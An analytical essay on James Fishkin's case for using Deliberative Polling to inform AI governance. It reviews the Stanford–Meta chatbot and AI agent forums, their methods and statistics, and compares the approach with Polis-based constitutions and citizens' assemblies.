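# James Fishkin's case for using public deliberation to help govern AI

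## Who James Fishkin is and what he claims about AI

James S. Fishkin is an American political scientist at Stanford University, best known for inventing Deliberative Polling. In a Deliberative Poll, researchers survey a representative sample of the public, give the participants balanced briefings, have them discuss the issue together and question experts, and then survey them again in private. Fishkin argues that the participants' final opinions are a better guide to the public's will than ordinary poll results, and that decision-makers should take those opinions seriously. Since 2023 his lab has applied the method to artificial intelligence, including chatbot behaviour, state legislation, and AI agents (systems that plan and carry out actions for a user, such as making a purchase).

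Fishkin conceived the method in 1988 and has since run it, with collaborators, about 160 times around the world. He directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which belongs to the university's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL). His profile there, Stanford CDDRL's *James S. Fishkin*, lists doctorates in political science from Yale and in philosophy from Cambridge, and a run of books on the same theme: *Democracy and Deliberation* (1991), *When the People Speak* (2009), *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (2018) and, in July 2025, *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?*

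### The problem he starts from

Fishkin thinks democracy has to connect what governments do with what the people want, and that it is surprisingly hard to find out what the people want. Part of the reason is that most people have little reason to study public questions. As he explained on the podcast The Creative Process, each voter has only one vote in millions and a living to earn. This is known as rational ignorance. Fishkin doesn't think voters are stupid, since someone who never reads up on electricity regulation is making sensible use of their time. But when millions of people do the same, the public knows little about much of what its government decides.

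People who know little about a subject will still answer a pollster's questions about it. In *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?*, a conversation with the podcaster Steve Grumbine, Fishkin described how the political scientist Philip Converse studied a question about the government's role in electric power that researchers had asked the same panel several times. Converse concluded that most of the panel had no opinion but answered anyway because they didn't want to admit it. He called these answers non-attitudes, and Fishkin calls them phantom opinions. George Bishop of the University of Cincinnati later asked people about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which does not exist, and they gave opinions on it too. The *Washington Post* asked about repealing the imaginary act, telling half the sample that Republicans wanted repeal and the other half that Democrats did, and the two halves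 gave different answers.

Opinions this lightly held are easy to sway, and Fishkin thinks they are being swayed by parties, advertisers, lobbies, and social media algorithms that show users what they already like. He also hopes that deliberation can reduce party polarization and make voters less tribal. Those hopes play little part in what he says about AI, which is mainly about how to learn what the public thinks at all.

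### Considered judgment and the four criteria

Fishkin wants to measure considered judgment, the opinion a person holds after weighing the main arguments for and against. This may be the opinion they started with. In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, a report on chatbots to which Fishkin contributed, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) note that some participants kept their initial views after hearing the counterarguments, and count those views as considered judgments too. A poll in which nobody changed their mind could still be informative, since it would show that the original opinions were more stable than they had seemed.

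Considered judgment is only part of his account of popular government. In an interview about the 2025 book, Salon's *Deliberative democracy*, the writer lists four criteria that a government must meet if it is to reflect the will of the people:

- Equal inclusion: everyone has the same chance to take part.
- Meaningful choice: the alternatives on offer differ in ways that matter.
- Consequential deliberation: people weigh the competing arguments, and the weighing can alter what they conclude.
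- Impact on policy: what they conclude affects what happens.

Familiar institutions meet some of these criteria but not others. A national election has a direct impact and includes every adult who wants to vote, but many voters have deliberated little. An expert commission may deliberate carefully while including almost nobody. A Deliberative Poll uses random sampling to promote inclusion and is designed to encourage deliberation, and its organizers can try to put real choices on the agenda. Its impact, however, depends on people outside the poll, who for AI are mostly company executives and legislators.

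### What he has said about AI

Fishkin does not appear to have published a full argument about governing AI in an essay or lecture. The role of AI was one of three topics in *Jim Fishkin on Deliberation and Democracy*, a half-hour interview recorded by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. In other interviews about the 2025 book, AI comes up mainly as a tool, because his lab's online platform uses it to moderate small groups. His views on public decisions about AI appear in co-authored research and in short statements in his lab's announcements.

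The earliest of these statements accompanied the results of a forum on chatbots that Meta, the owner of Facebook, sponsored in October 2023 with samples from four countries. Fishkin said in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* that AI "poses novel challenges" and that the deliberations had revealed the public's considered judgments about the proper uses of AI.

By 2025 Fishkin's language was more political. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab was preparing an Industry-Wide Forum, a Deliberative Poll on AI agents run with several technology companies. In the lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, Fishkin called the forum "a crucial step in democratizing the discourse around AI agents" and said it would make sure the public's voice was heard in a representative and thoughtful way.

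He went further still when the results came out in 2026, saying in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* that involving the public in shaping how agents behave meant building trust and "ensuring these powerful tools align with societal values". Taken literally, this is more than any poll can do. The 503 participants could tell six companies what they wanted, but whether an agent asks before it spends someone's money depends on what those companies build. It is probably fairer to read the line as a hope expressed in a press release, which also quoted executives at Cohere and Meta.

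Some of the research concerns governments. Fishkin co-wrote *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a Deliberative Poll the team ran in Norway about using AI to place refugees, run a welfare-to-work program and decide on parole. The team wanted to put "society in-the-loop", a phrase that extends the engineering term "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks an automated system, to the public as a whole. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held another poll of Americans on the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which regulates predictive algorithms in decisions on matters such as jobs, healthcare and housing. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, Congress had passed little on AI, while most states had introduced bills.

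Chang and colleagues make perhaps the most ambitious claim, writing that the questions in the 2023 forum amounted to "the beginnings of a social contract" between people and chatbots. In political philosophy, a social contract is a set of terms that everyone living under them could accept. Fishkin is one of the report's nine contributors, so the phrase may not be his.

### The argument as a whole

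Put together from these texts and from his general theory, the argument has five steps:

1. A few people in companies and governments now set rules for AI that affect almost everyone.
2. The people who have to live with those rules have a stake in them and should have a say.
3. Most people's unprompted opinions about unfamiliar technology are thin.
4. A representative sample that deliberates shows what the public would think if it were informed.
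5. Those who set the rules should therefore give the sample's judgment weight.

The claim that a few people set the rules is hard to dispute for company products. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, makes this point in *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025), which starts from press reports about Meta's internal guidelines for AI behaviour. The claim is weaker for legislation, because state lawmakers are also few but they hold public debates and voters can remove them.

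The claim that people should have a say is a moral one, so no survey can prove it. Adam Fefer states it most directly in *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a research brief for Fishkin's center, Stanford CDDRL, which argues that people have a right to discuss the policies that affect them and to understand the reasons for them. Fishkin told Grumbine much the same, adding that a state run on expert cost-benefit analysis, however benign, is a technocracy and not a democracy. Decision-makers certainly face some public unease. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported a poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast, but wanting a say doesn't entitle people to one. A company could reply that its customers already have a say because they can stop using the product. That works fairly well for a chatbot subscription, but a prisoner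 whose parole depends on an algorithm that someone else bought can't opt out.

The evidence that public opinion on AI is thin is more mixed than Fishkin's examples from electricity policy suggest. In a June 2026 survey of 3,008 registered American voters, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent ranked AI among their top two issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Some of that 27 percent may be phantom opinion, a dramatic answer to a question the respondent had never thought about. Or people may believe it and see nothing they can do. The survey results are consistent with both explanations. People also know some AI systems better than others. About 60 percent of the participants in the 2023 forum had already used ChatGPT, according to Chang and colleagues, and someone who uses a chatbot every day has more experience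 to draw on than someone asked about software that screens housing applications. Fishkin's premise seems most likely to hold for systems that people rarely see or that barely exist yet.

The claim that a deliberating sample shows what the whole public would think if it deliberated is partly testable. Researchers can check whether the sample resembles the population, and whether its opinions moved more than those of comparable people who did not deliberate. They cannot check the result against the whole public's deliberated opinion, because the whole public never deliberates. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) objects that a Deliberative Poll therefore reports a hypothetical public will and does not change the actual one. *DeliberationBench* (2026), by contrast, accepts the hypothetical will as a standard and uses Deliberative Polls to judge how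 AI models influence their users' views.

Fishkin accepts that the result is hypothetical, since he designed the method to show what people *would* think. He told Salon that others should care because the participants resemble the rest of the country and changed their views for coherent reasons, which makes those reasons worth hearing. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, which he wrote with colleagues, adds that if the sample is representative, its arguments should carry some weight with the wider public too. This is a good reason to listen to the participants but a weaker reason to obey them, since a citizen who didn't take part can hear the same arguments and remain unpersuaded.

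So the conclusion needs one more moral premise, usually unstated, that what people would think after deliberation deserves more weight than what they think now. If most of the public wanted to ban some use of AI, but a deliberating sample came to accept it with safeguards, the data would not show whether a legislature should follow the sample. This case is plausible, because the Norwegian participants became more supportive of AI in public decisions as they learned more about it.

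### How much weight?

"Weight" can mean several things. Decision-makers might treat the results as useful evidence that they are free to ignore. They might owe the public a reasoned answer, so a company that rejected a recommendation would have to explain why. Or they might have to follow the results.

For AI, Fishkin explicitly defends something close to the mildest version. He talks about revealing judgments and making voices heard, and has not asked for a duty to respond, let alone a duty to comply. The lab's pitch to companies is milder still. In its 2025 announcement of the Industry-Wide Forum, the lab promised them trust, legitimacy and help with industry standards, but also better "product market fit", meaning foresight into what users will want. A firm that consults the public to improve product market fit has no reason to follow the answer when doing so would reduce profits. It also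 has little reason to care about people who will never use its product but may have to live with it.

His general theory requires more, since impact on policy is one of his four criteria, and he told Grumbine that people's views have to "make a difference". If a company can quietly shelve the results, that impact is not guaranteed. But he does not say that the results should be binding. When Grumbine pressed him on whether such a body would advise or decide, he said this "would have to be worked out". He has no objection in principle to a binding result on a specific question, and speaks warmly of a South Korean poll that settled whether to finish two nuclear reactors. However, he resists replacing elected institutions with random samples, because elections let everybody take part.

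That reason for restraint is much weaker inside a technology company, where the public has no vote to protect. Fishkin told Grumbine that shareholder democracy "doesn't work at all" and that deliberation could help reform it. But most of the people a company's chatbot advises, or its agent deals with, are not shareholders.

Siu goes further than Fishkin. In her September 2025 essay, she argues that even well-intentioned companies will fall short when they work alone and under competitive pressure, and that "voluntary experiments aren't enough". She wants companies to make public input an essential part of product development, and policymakers to build institutions that encourage them to do so. Fishkin's published statements on AI contain no comparable demand. However, her proposals are more cautious than the essay's title. She asks policymakers to "incentivize" deliberation but does not ask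 them to require it, and she does not propose that the public's conclusions should override a company's own.

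## How a Deliberative Poll works and how it differs from other ways of asking the public

Whether a deliberating sample can stand in for the whole public depends on who turned up, what they read and heard, and how researchers measured the change in their opinions. The October 2023 forum on chatbots is a convenient example because Chang and colleagues published most of the figures. Fishkin's lab ran it with Meta and the Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The forum was effectively four simultaneous polls, because participants from each country deliberated separately in their own language.

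### The procedure, step by step

The poll began with a baseline survey, in which the polling firm YouGov interviewed about 4,000 adults in each country about chatbots and asked whether they would like to join a series of online discussions. The survey recorded people's opinions before the organizers gave them anything to read. Without it, nobody could tell whether the participants started with unusual views and whether they later changed their minds.

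The organizers then divided the interested respondents into people they would invite and a control group, who would answer a second survey without any briefing or discussion in between. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Polarization*, a reanalysis of the data, that this assignment was random. The control group is there because opinions can change for reasons other than deliberation, such as something in the news or having answered the same questions before. Being asked twice does seem to matter, since Goyal and colleagues found that the controls' answers were closer together the second time.

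Invited participants could read or watch a briefing on 38 proposals, with arguments for and against each. An advisory committee vetted the briefing and supplied many of the experts who later answered questions. The briefing should give everyone a common set of facts and expose them to the case against their own view. How well it does so depends on the committee and the choice of proposals.

Over the last weekend of October, participants alternated between small video groups and larger sessions with experts. The groups met on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which Fishkin's lab developed with a team led by the computer scientist Ashish Goel. No human moderator sits in the group. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe what the software does instead:

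- Anyone who wants to speak joins a queue that the whole group can see, and gets 45 seconds per turn. Others can break in for 15 seconds.
- If someone stays silent, typically for three minutes, the software privately invites them to speak. Sometimes it suggests an argument from the briefing that the group has barely touched.
- The group can vote to move to the next topic. If it never does, the software moves it on once the discussion has run 20 percent over its time.

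The queue and the prompts are meant to stop confident talkers from dominating. Fishkin's lab tells its human moderators not to give opinions, correct false statements or push for agreement, and the software follows the same rules. A false claim therefore stands until another participant or an expert challenges it.

Fishkin told Salon that the platform "intervenes if people are uncivil to each other". According to its builders, the software scores live transcripts for abusive language and asks the rest of the group about a suspect remark, but a human supervisor decides whether to silence or remove the speaker.

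At the end of a session, each group spends about 15 minutes writing and ranking questions, and picks two for a panel of experts who disagree. The experts only answer the groups' questions and give no speeches. This lets participants fill gaps in the briefing and limits the organizers' control over what participants hear.

Finally, participants answer the survey again in private. The group doesn't have to agree because, Fishkin argues, people who must reach a joint verdict tend to go along with the crowd. The private survey removes that pressure at the end, although participants may still have felt some of it during the discussion.

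According to Gelauff and colleagues, 1,602 people joined at least one small group in the 2023 forum and spent a total of 3,243 hours there, or about two hours each out of 3.8 scheduled. The 38 proposals fell under a dozen broader questions, so the average participant had roughly ten minutes of group discussion per question, shared with about nine other people. This is much more thought than a telephone poll requires, but it is hardly exhaustive.

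Some evidence suggests that reasons matter in these discussions. Goyal and colleagues studied an earlier event on the same platform, with 617 participants from American colleges, and used a language model to classify 6,232 statements from the transcripts. Groups tended to move toward the side that more speakers had supported, and this link was stronger where speakers had justified their positions well. Conformity could explain the overall tendency, but it would not by itself explain the stronger link. The study is observational, so it can't show that the reasons caused the change.

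### How representative were the participants?

The number of people shrank at each stage of recruitment:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Answered the baseline survey | 16,344 |
| Said they were interested | 5,476 |
| Received an invitation | 3,974 |
| Took part and finished | 1,545 |
| Went into the control group | 1,502 |
| Finished as controls | 1,108 |

The only strictly random step was the split between people who were invited and the control group. YouGov draws its samples from opt-in panels, whose members are already unusual in having signed up to take surveys. Two thirds of the people it interviewed did not want to join the discussions, and only about 39 percent of those invited came. The final participants were 9.4 percent of the people interviewed.

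Among the American participants, 68 percent had at least some tertiary education, a figure that includes people who started college but never finished. The share is 62.3 percent in a later table of the same report. Chang and colleagues don't explain the gap, but weighting is a likely reason. If so, the raw sample overrepresented people with at least some college by about six percentage points.

The lab's answer to doubts about the sample begins with weighting. YouGov counted people from underrepresented groups more heavily and people from overrepresented groups less, until the sample matched each country's population on age, gender and education, and in the United States on race as well. This corrects for having too many graduates, but it would not make the sample representative if the people without degrees who gave up a weekend to discuss chatbots were more curious about technology than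 other people without degrees.

The lab's second answer is to compare the two groups' opinions before the forum. Participants and controls gave significantly different ratings to three proposals in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. With 36 proposals and the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about two such differences in each country, so these results are reassuring. In Germany, however, the groups differed on 13 of the 36. The largest gap, about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, was over whether users should be free to have romantic relationships with chatbots. Chang and colleagues fairly reply that the gaps were small and that both groups leaned the same way, but 13 differences are too many to attribute to chance.

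The controls had also said they were interested, so the comparison shows only whether the people who came resembled other interested people. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that interested people resemble everyone else. To test that, the lab would need to compare the participants with the nearly 11,000 people who took the baseline survey and declined, and its published check on attitudes doesn't make that comparison.

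Fishkin told Salon that his recruiters don't tell people the topic in advance, so enthusiasts for a subject can't easily select themselves. But a questionnaire about chatbots strongly hints at the topic.

The lab used a better sample for a 2021 poll on climate and energy. According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, the research organization NORC drew 962 participants and 661 controls from a probability-based panel. A polling organization picks the members of such a panel at random and invites them. People can refuse, but they can't sign themselves up. The weakness of the 2023 sample therefore results partly from a choice about recruitment, and organizers with enough money could reduce it.

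### Measuring what the forum changed

To separate the effect of the forum from everything else, the lab uses a calculation called difference in differences:

**Effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)**

One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve their service, even without telling them. Respondents rated it from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The American averages were:

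| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.965 |
| Control group | 5.14 | 4.77 | −0.368 |

Subtracting the second change from the first gives −0.597. Chang and colleagues report −0.595, presumably because they used unrounded figures. The forum therefore seems to have lowered support by about 0.6 points. Support also fell among people who had not deliberated, by more than a third as much as among participants, so quoting the participants' raw drop of nearly a full point would exaggerate the forum's effect by about 60 percent.

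The calculation assumes that, without the forum, the participants' opinions would have changed as much as the controls' did. Random assignment makes that plausible for everyone who was invited, but most of them did not attend, while 74 percent of the controls finished. The people who came may already have been more willing to change their minds.

The result reflects the whole experience, including the briefing, the experts and whatever people did at home, so it doesn't isolate the effect of discussion. In the United States, the share of participants who had ever used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5 to 71.3 percent between the surveys, so some of them may have changed their minds after trying one.

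Averages can also miss changes in opinion, since the average stays the same when two people swap positions. Goyal and colleagues therefore ranked people from least to most supportive on each question and measured how much the order changed. On 93 percent of the questions in the 2023 forum, the order changed more among participants than among controls, so deliberation evidently did more than push everyone in the same direction.

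### Can software replace a human moderator?

The best evidence comes from Finland. Herne and Grönlund's *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* describes an experiment with 671 people recruited from a random sample of 30,000. The researchers randomly assigned them to meet face to face with human moderators, on Zoom with human moderators, or on the Stanford platform with automated moderation.

Participants discussed citizens' initiatives on drug policy and fuel prices. In all three conditions, participants learned and opinions moved in the same direction. The shifts differed slightly in size, but overall the format made no difference to the outcome. In Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, an account from one of the organizing bodies, Herne adds that the automated version was considerably cheaper.

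The experiment had only a couple of hundred people in each condition, so it could easily have missed small differences. It was also not fully independent of the platform's creators, since Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues presented an earlier version of the study. Still, random assignment makes it much stronger evidence than a comparison of satisfaction scores from separate events. Gelauff and colleagues report that a second randomized trial, in Nepal, mostly reached the same result with audio-only discussions and poorer technology.

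Moving online has drawbacks that these results don't measure. Gelauff and colleagues concede that they have found no substitute for the coffee breaks and shared meals at which participants get to know one another. Some people also lack a quiet room or struggle with the technology. Nesta, a British innovation charity, compared online and face-to-face deliberation and found that people enjoyed meeting in person slightly more, though it thought the difference would rarely justify the expense.

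Automated moderation poses a further problem when the topic is AI itself. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, found that people expect worse deliberation when AI moderates. Their willingness to take part also depended on their view of the technology, with people who saw benefits in AI responding more favourably than people who saw risks. If invitees know that software will run the discussion, a poll about AI could lose some of the people who are most worried about it. Comparing automated with human moderation after people have agreed to come, as the Finnish experiment did, would not reveal this loss.

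### Polls and online consultations

The 2023 forum's baseline survey was an ordinary opinion poll, with more than ten times as many respondents as the forum had participants. A Deliberative Poll accepts a smaller and somewhat less representative sample to get better-informed answers. This tradeoff makes most sense for unfamiliar systems, where people's opinions are least developed.

The two methods are alike in one respect. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that participants in a Deliberative Poll still choose among options that somebody else has written. A person who thinks all 38 proposals miss the point can say so in the discussion but cannot record that view in the final survey.

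Crowdsourcing lets the public write the options. Aitamurto and Landemore (2016), in *Crowdsourced Deliberation*, studied a Finnish reform of the law on off-road traffic in which anyone could contribute online. They concluded that the exchanges qualified as democratic deliberation. Fishkin and his co-authors wrote in *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* that self-selected voices are likely to be both unrepresentative and non-deliberative. The Finnish case counts against the second claim but not the first, since snowmobile owners have more reason than most people to comment on an off-road traffic law.

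Polis, an online tool for mapping opinion, also lets participants write the options. They submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. Software then groups people who vote alike and finds statements that appeal to every group. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis in 2023 to draft a public "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

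To choose among the statements, the researchers estimated the share of each opinion group that agreed with each statement and multiplied those shares. There were two groups, so a statement with 90 percent support in one and 80 percent in the other would have scored 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. A statement that one group loved and the other rejected could not reach the cutoff. This protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also favours principles that few people would argue with.

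A survey company recruited a sample for the exercise that matched American adults on age, gender, income and region, but not on race, which the company's tools could not track. The researchers screened out anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, after pilot runs without this filter had produced poor data.

The difficulty Huang and colleagues had supports Fishkin's diagnosis, since people who knew nothing about the subject did not give useful answers. Fishkin would have briefed those people and included them, but Huang and colleagues left them out, and so lost the views of people who may have to live with AI without having followed the news about it. Participants also had no balanced briefing, no live discussion and no experts to question, so the constitution records what they already agreed on more than what they would have concluded after debating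 the issues.

Some designs fall in between. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes sessions on the online platform Remesh in which 200 to 300 people, recruited to match the American census, learned about an issue and deliberated before giving their views. Facilitators could add new questions when unexpected ideas came up, which a Deliberative Poll can't do without losing its before-and-after comparison.

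### Citizens' assemblies

The closest alternative to a Deliberative Poll is the citizens' assembly, a randomly invited group that meets over weeks or months and agrees on joint recommendations. Fishkin raised three objections to assemblies in his Salon interview. Their organizers often don't survey members' opinions at the start, so nobody knows whether those opinions were typical or how much they changed. The long commitment attracts people who already care about the subject. Having to agree on a result also exposes members to the same pressures as jurors, among whom more educated and advantaged people tend to dominate.

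His main example was the French climate convention. He said the organizers sent 400,000 text messages to find 150 people and never checked whether those people were especially interested in climate.

The missing survey is a fault, but an assembly can avoid it, where the law allows, by questioning its members on the first day. Fishkin told Salon that the law barred the Irish organizers from collecting members' opinions, while the French simply didn't collect them. The difference in commitment is one of degree. A weekend is easier to spare than a year, but two thirds of the people YouGov interviewed still turned it down. The comparison with juries goes too far, because assembly members don't have to reach a unanimous verdict. An assembly can vote by secret ballot and publish the split, as the Irish assembly on abortion did. Advantaged members may still dominate the discussion before the vote.

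Defenders of assemblies also have a different aim. Hélène Landemore, the political theorist who co-wrote the study of the Finnish traffic law, argues that citizens chosen by lot should be able to make laws as well as advise on them. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* makes a related case for assemblies as a way to "broaden who has power" and to help people work toward shared decisions. If the purpose is to decide something together, members have to reach agreement.

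Fishkin's method doesn't require participants to agree on recommendations, which can make its results harder to use. After deliberating in 2023, majorities in all four countries wanted chatbots to draw on a user's online activity if the user gave permission. Majorities in all four also wanted chatbots to prioritize standardized answers that don't rely on user data. A person can consistently hold both views, but a company still has to decide which kind of chatbot to offer by default. An assembly would have had to debate the two options and recommend one.

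## What the deliberations on AI found

Since the October 2023 forum on chatbots, Fishkin's lab has run four more polls on AI products and AI law:

| Date | Where | Participants | Control group | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | 1,108 | How should chatbots treat their users? |
| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | 1,033 | How proactive and personal should AI agents be? |
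| October 2025 | United States; Colorado | 202; 52 | 273; 67 | How should the law regulate algorithms that make decisions about people? |
| November 2025 | United States and India | 503 | Not stated | How should people use AI agents? |
| November 2025 | United States; India | 319; 261 | Size not stated | What should AI glasses record, and who should decide? |

The 2024 sample size comes from Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, and the control group's size comes from Chang and colleagues' April 2025 report on that forum. The fourth row is the Industry-Wide Forum. When its results came out, Siu said a second forum, with more companies, would follow later in 2026. In August 2026, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's list of its technology polls, *Understanding AI Adoption*, included the 2025 forum but not yet a second one.

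The 2023 figures are the most useful because they include the control group's answers to both surveys. The reports on AI glasses give before-and-after figures for participants only, so they can't show how much opinion would have changed anyway.

### Consent and control

Participants in the 2023 forum would let chatbots do a good deal, provided the people affected knew about it. Chang and colleagues asked about several practices both with and without a safeguard. These are the percentages in favour after deliberation:

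| Chatbots should... | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use past conversations, even without telling the user | 30 | 25 | 38 | 34 |
| use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | 83 | 81 | 88 | 78 |
| use the user's online activity | 65 | 32 | 59 | 43 |
| use online activity with the user's permission | 83 | 58 | 80 | 71 |
| be as humanlike as possible, even without telling the user | 24 | 15 | 19 | 19 |
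| be as humanlike as possible if the user knows | 63 | 58 | 62 | 52 |
| help with a user's relationships without the other person knowing | 29 | 18 | 19 | 26 |
| help with a user's relationships only if the other person knows | 57 | 62 | 54 | 52 |

Adding the safeguard raised support every time, usually from a minority to a majority. But in these questions, respondents didn't have to choose between a more private chatbot and a more useful one, so the answers don't show how much usefulness people would give up for privacy.

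Participants also considered how often a chatbot should remind users that it is a bot, which involved a trade-off because frequent reminders would interrupt the conversation. After deliberation, the share of Americans who wanted a reminder with every answer fell from 34 to 19 percent. Support for periodic reminders rose from 27 to 37 percent, and for a single notice at registration from 30 to 39 percent. Only 3 percent wanted no notice. No option won a majority in any of the four countries, so a company that wanted to follow public opinion would know that it should disclose the bot, but not how often.

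Participants in the 2024 forum considered similar questions about AI agents that remember their users' habits. According to Stanford CDDRL, they preferred actively choosing what the agent remembers to having memory on by default or being asked only once.

AI glasses raise the same issue for bystanders, who can't adjust the settings on a stranger's glasses. In its reports on the American and Indian forums, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) found that support for recording only on the wearer's instruction rose from 73 to 86 percent in the United States and stayed at 81 percent in India. The countries differed more over glasses that process everything around them and record automatically. Support for these fell from 18 to 16 percent in the United States and from 53 to 39 percent in India. Participants worried about the privacy of people who didn't want to be recorded and about leaks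 of sensitive data. Many made exceptions for emergencies and for wearers with disabilities, who might need the glasses to interpret their surroundings continuously.

The forums also asked who should decide how people use the glasses in public:

| Percentage in favour after deliberation | US | India |
|---|---|---|
| People should decide for themselves | 68 | 71 |
| Governments should decide | 39 | 74 |
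| Companies should decide | 24 | 53 |
| The AI assistant on the glasses should decide | 20 | 50 |
| There should be no rules | 24 | 37 |

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* describes the Indian result as "a slight preference for governments", which is a generous reading of a three-point gap. Since 74 percent of Indian participants supported government control and 71 percent supported individual choice, at least 45 percent supported both. They may have wanted several parties to share the decision, or some of them may have tended to agree with any proposal in the survey. They didn't agree with everything, since only 37 percent wanted no rules. An Indian official could not treat the 74 percent as a clear mandate to regulate when nearly as many wanted to leave the matter to individuals.

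American participants' support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules on AI glasses rose from 63 to 80 percent, one of the largest changes in the forum. Eighty percent of Indian participants also supported this. Many participants worried about students cheating.

### Humanlike and romantic chatbots

The 2023 participants were divided over whether chatbots should seem human. Support for humanlike chatbots rose from 38 to 54 percent in Spain, but ended between 40 and 48 percent in the other three countries. Participants agreed more about romance. After deliberating, between 73 and 78 percent in each country wanted developers to train chatbots to offer only friendly companionship. About 37 percent in each country thought informed users should be free to use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships.

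Views in the United States differed widely by age, which these national figures don't show. Before deliberation, Americans under 45 were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more favourable than older Americans to romantic use and to several related freedoms. The gap narrowed only a little. A rule based on the overall result would therefore suit older Americans much better than younger ones, and Fishkin's theory doesn't cover whether a company should give extra weight to the people most likely to use the feature.

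Disclosure also made chatbots that respond to users' emotional cues more acceptable. Majorities in all four countries would allow this if users knew about it, from 61 percent in the United States to 76 percent in Germany. The 2024 participants also favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

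### Agents that act in medicine and finance

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it acts on its conclusions. Participants in the Industry-Wide Forum were happy for agents to take on repetitive or low-risk tasks, but were wary of complex medical and financial ones. They became more open to these when the proposal included safeguards, such as asking the user for final approval. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also preferred agents that fit their culture, as long as the agent asked about their customs rather than guessing from their location or language.

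Neither Meta's summary nor the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement gives percentages for these findings, so it is unclear whether final approval won over a majority or only softened the opposition. Approval also protects people better in some tasks than in others. Most people can check the price before an agent buys a plane ticket, but few can tell whether an agent has picked the right dose of a drug.

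In the American report on AI glasses, participants in cities, suburbs and rural areas were all less willing to share financial data than their preferences. After deliberation, they rated their willingness to share financial data, in exchange for help with investments or a tax return, at 4.5 out of 10 in cities, 4.6 in suburbs and 3.1 in rural areas. For sharing their preferences to get recommendations, for example about a vacation, the ratings were 5.8, 5.7 and 4.1.

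### The Colorado provisions

The October 2025 poll is the closest the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has come to testing public opinion on an actual American AI law. Participants considered consumers' rights and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or deploy predictive algorithms. The lab summarizes the topics and samples on its website and leaves participants' opinions of the provisions to a separate final report.

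The small samples limit what a legislator could learn from any of those verdicts. Even a perfectly random sample of 52 Coloradans would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so participants could split 60–40 even if the state were evenly divided. The national sample of 202 has a margin of about 7 points, but most of those people don't live under Colorado's law.

### How much did deliberation change minds?

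Chang and colleagues compared participants in the 2023 forum with the control group on 36 measures. The average change among participants differed significantly from that among controls on 4 measures in the United States, 7 in Brazil, 8 in Germany and 11 in Spain. Here too, chance alone would produce about two such differences per country. If the measures were independent, chance would produce four or more about one time in ten, so the American count is weak evidence that deliberation changed anything. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the counts in Brazil and Spain.

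The German count of eight significant changes probably overstates the effect of deliberation. German participants and controls had disagreed on 13 proposals before the forum began, and five of the eight changes concern those proposals. In all five, the gap between the groups shrank. Some shrinkage would be expected if part of the initial gap was random, because unusually high or low averages tend to be less extreme when researchers measure them again. On one of the five, about using a chatbot's help in a relationship without telling the other person, support barely changed among the participants but fell by about 0.6 points on the ten-point scale among the controls, who had not deliberated.

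Comparing results on the same question across countries gives stronger evidence than counting significant results within one. In all four countries, participants became less willing than the controls to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, and more supportive of it when users know about the use and can delete the conversations. Both changes were significant in Brazil, Spain and the United States. Four separately recruited samples are unlikely to shift in the same direction by chance, so deliberation probably strengthened people's demand for control over their data.

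The forum probably also produced some real changes that the analysis did not detect. The United States sample had only 393 participants and about 240 controls, so even a difference of 0.44 points between the groups' changes was not statistically significant. Averages also hide changes in opposite directions that cancel out, which Goyal and colleagues found happened often in this forum. Still, most average opinions stayed roughly the same after deliberation.

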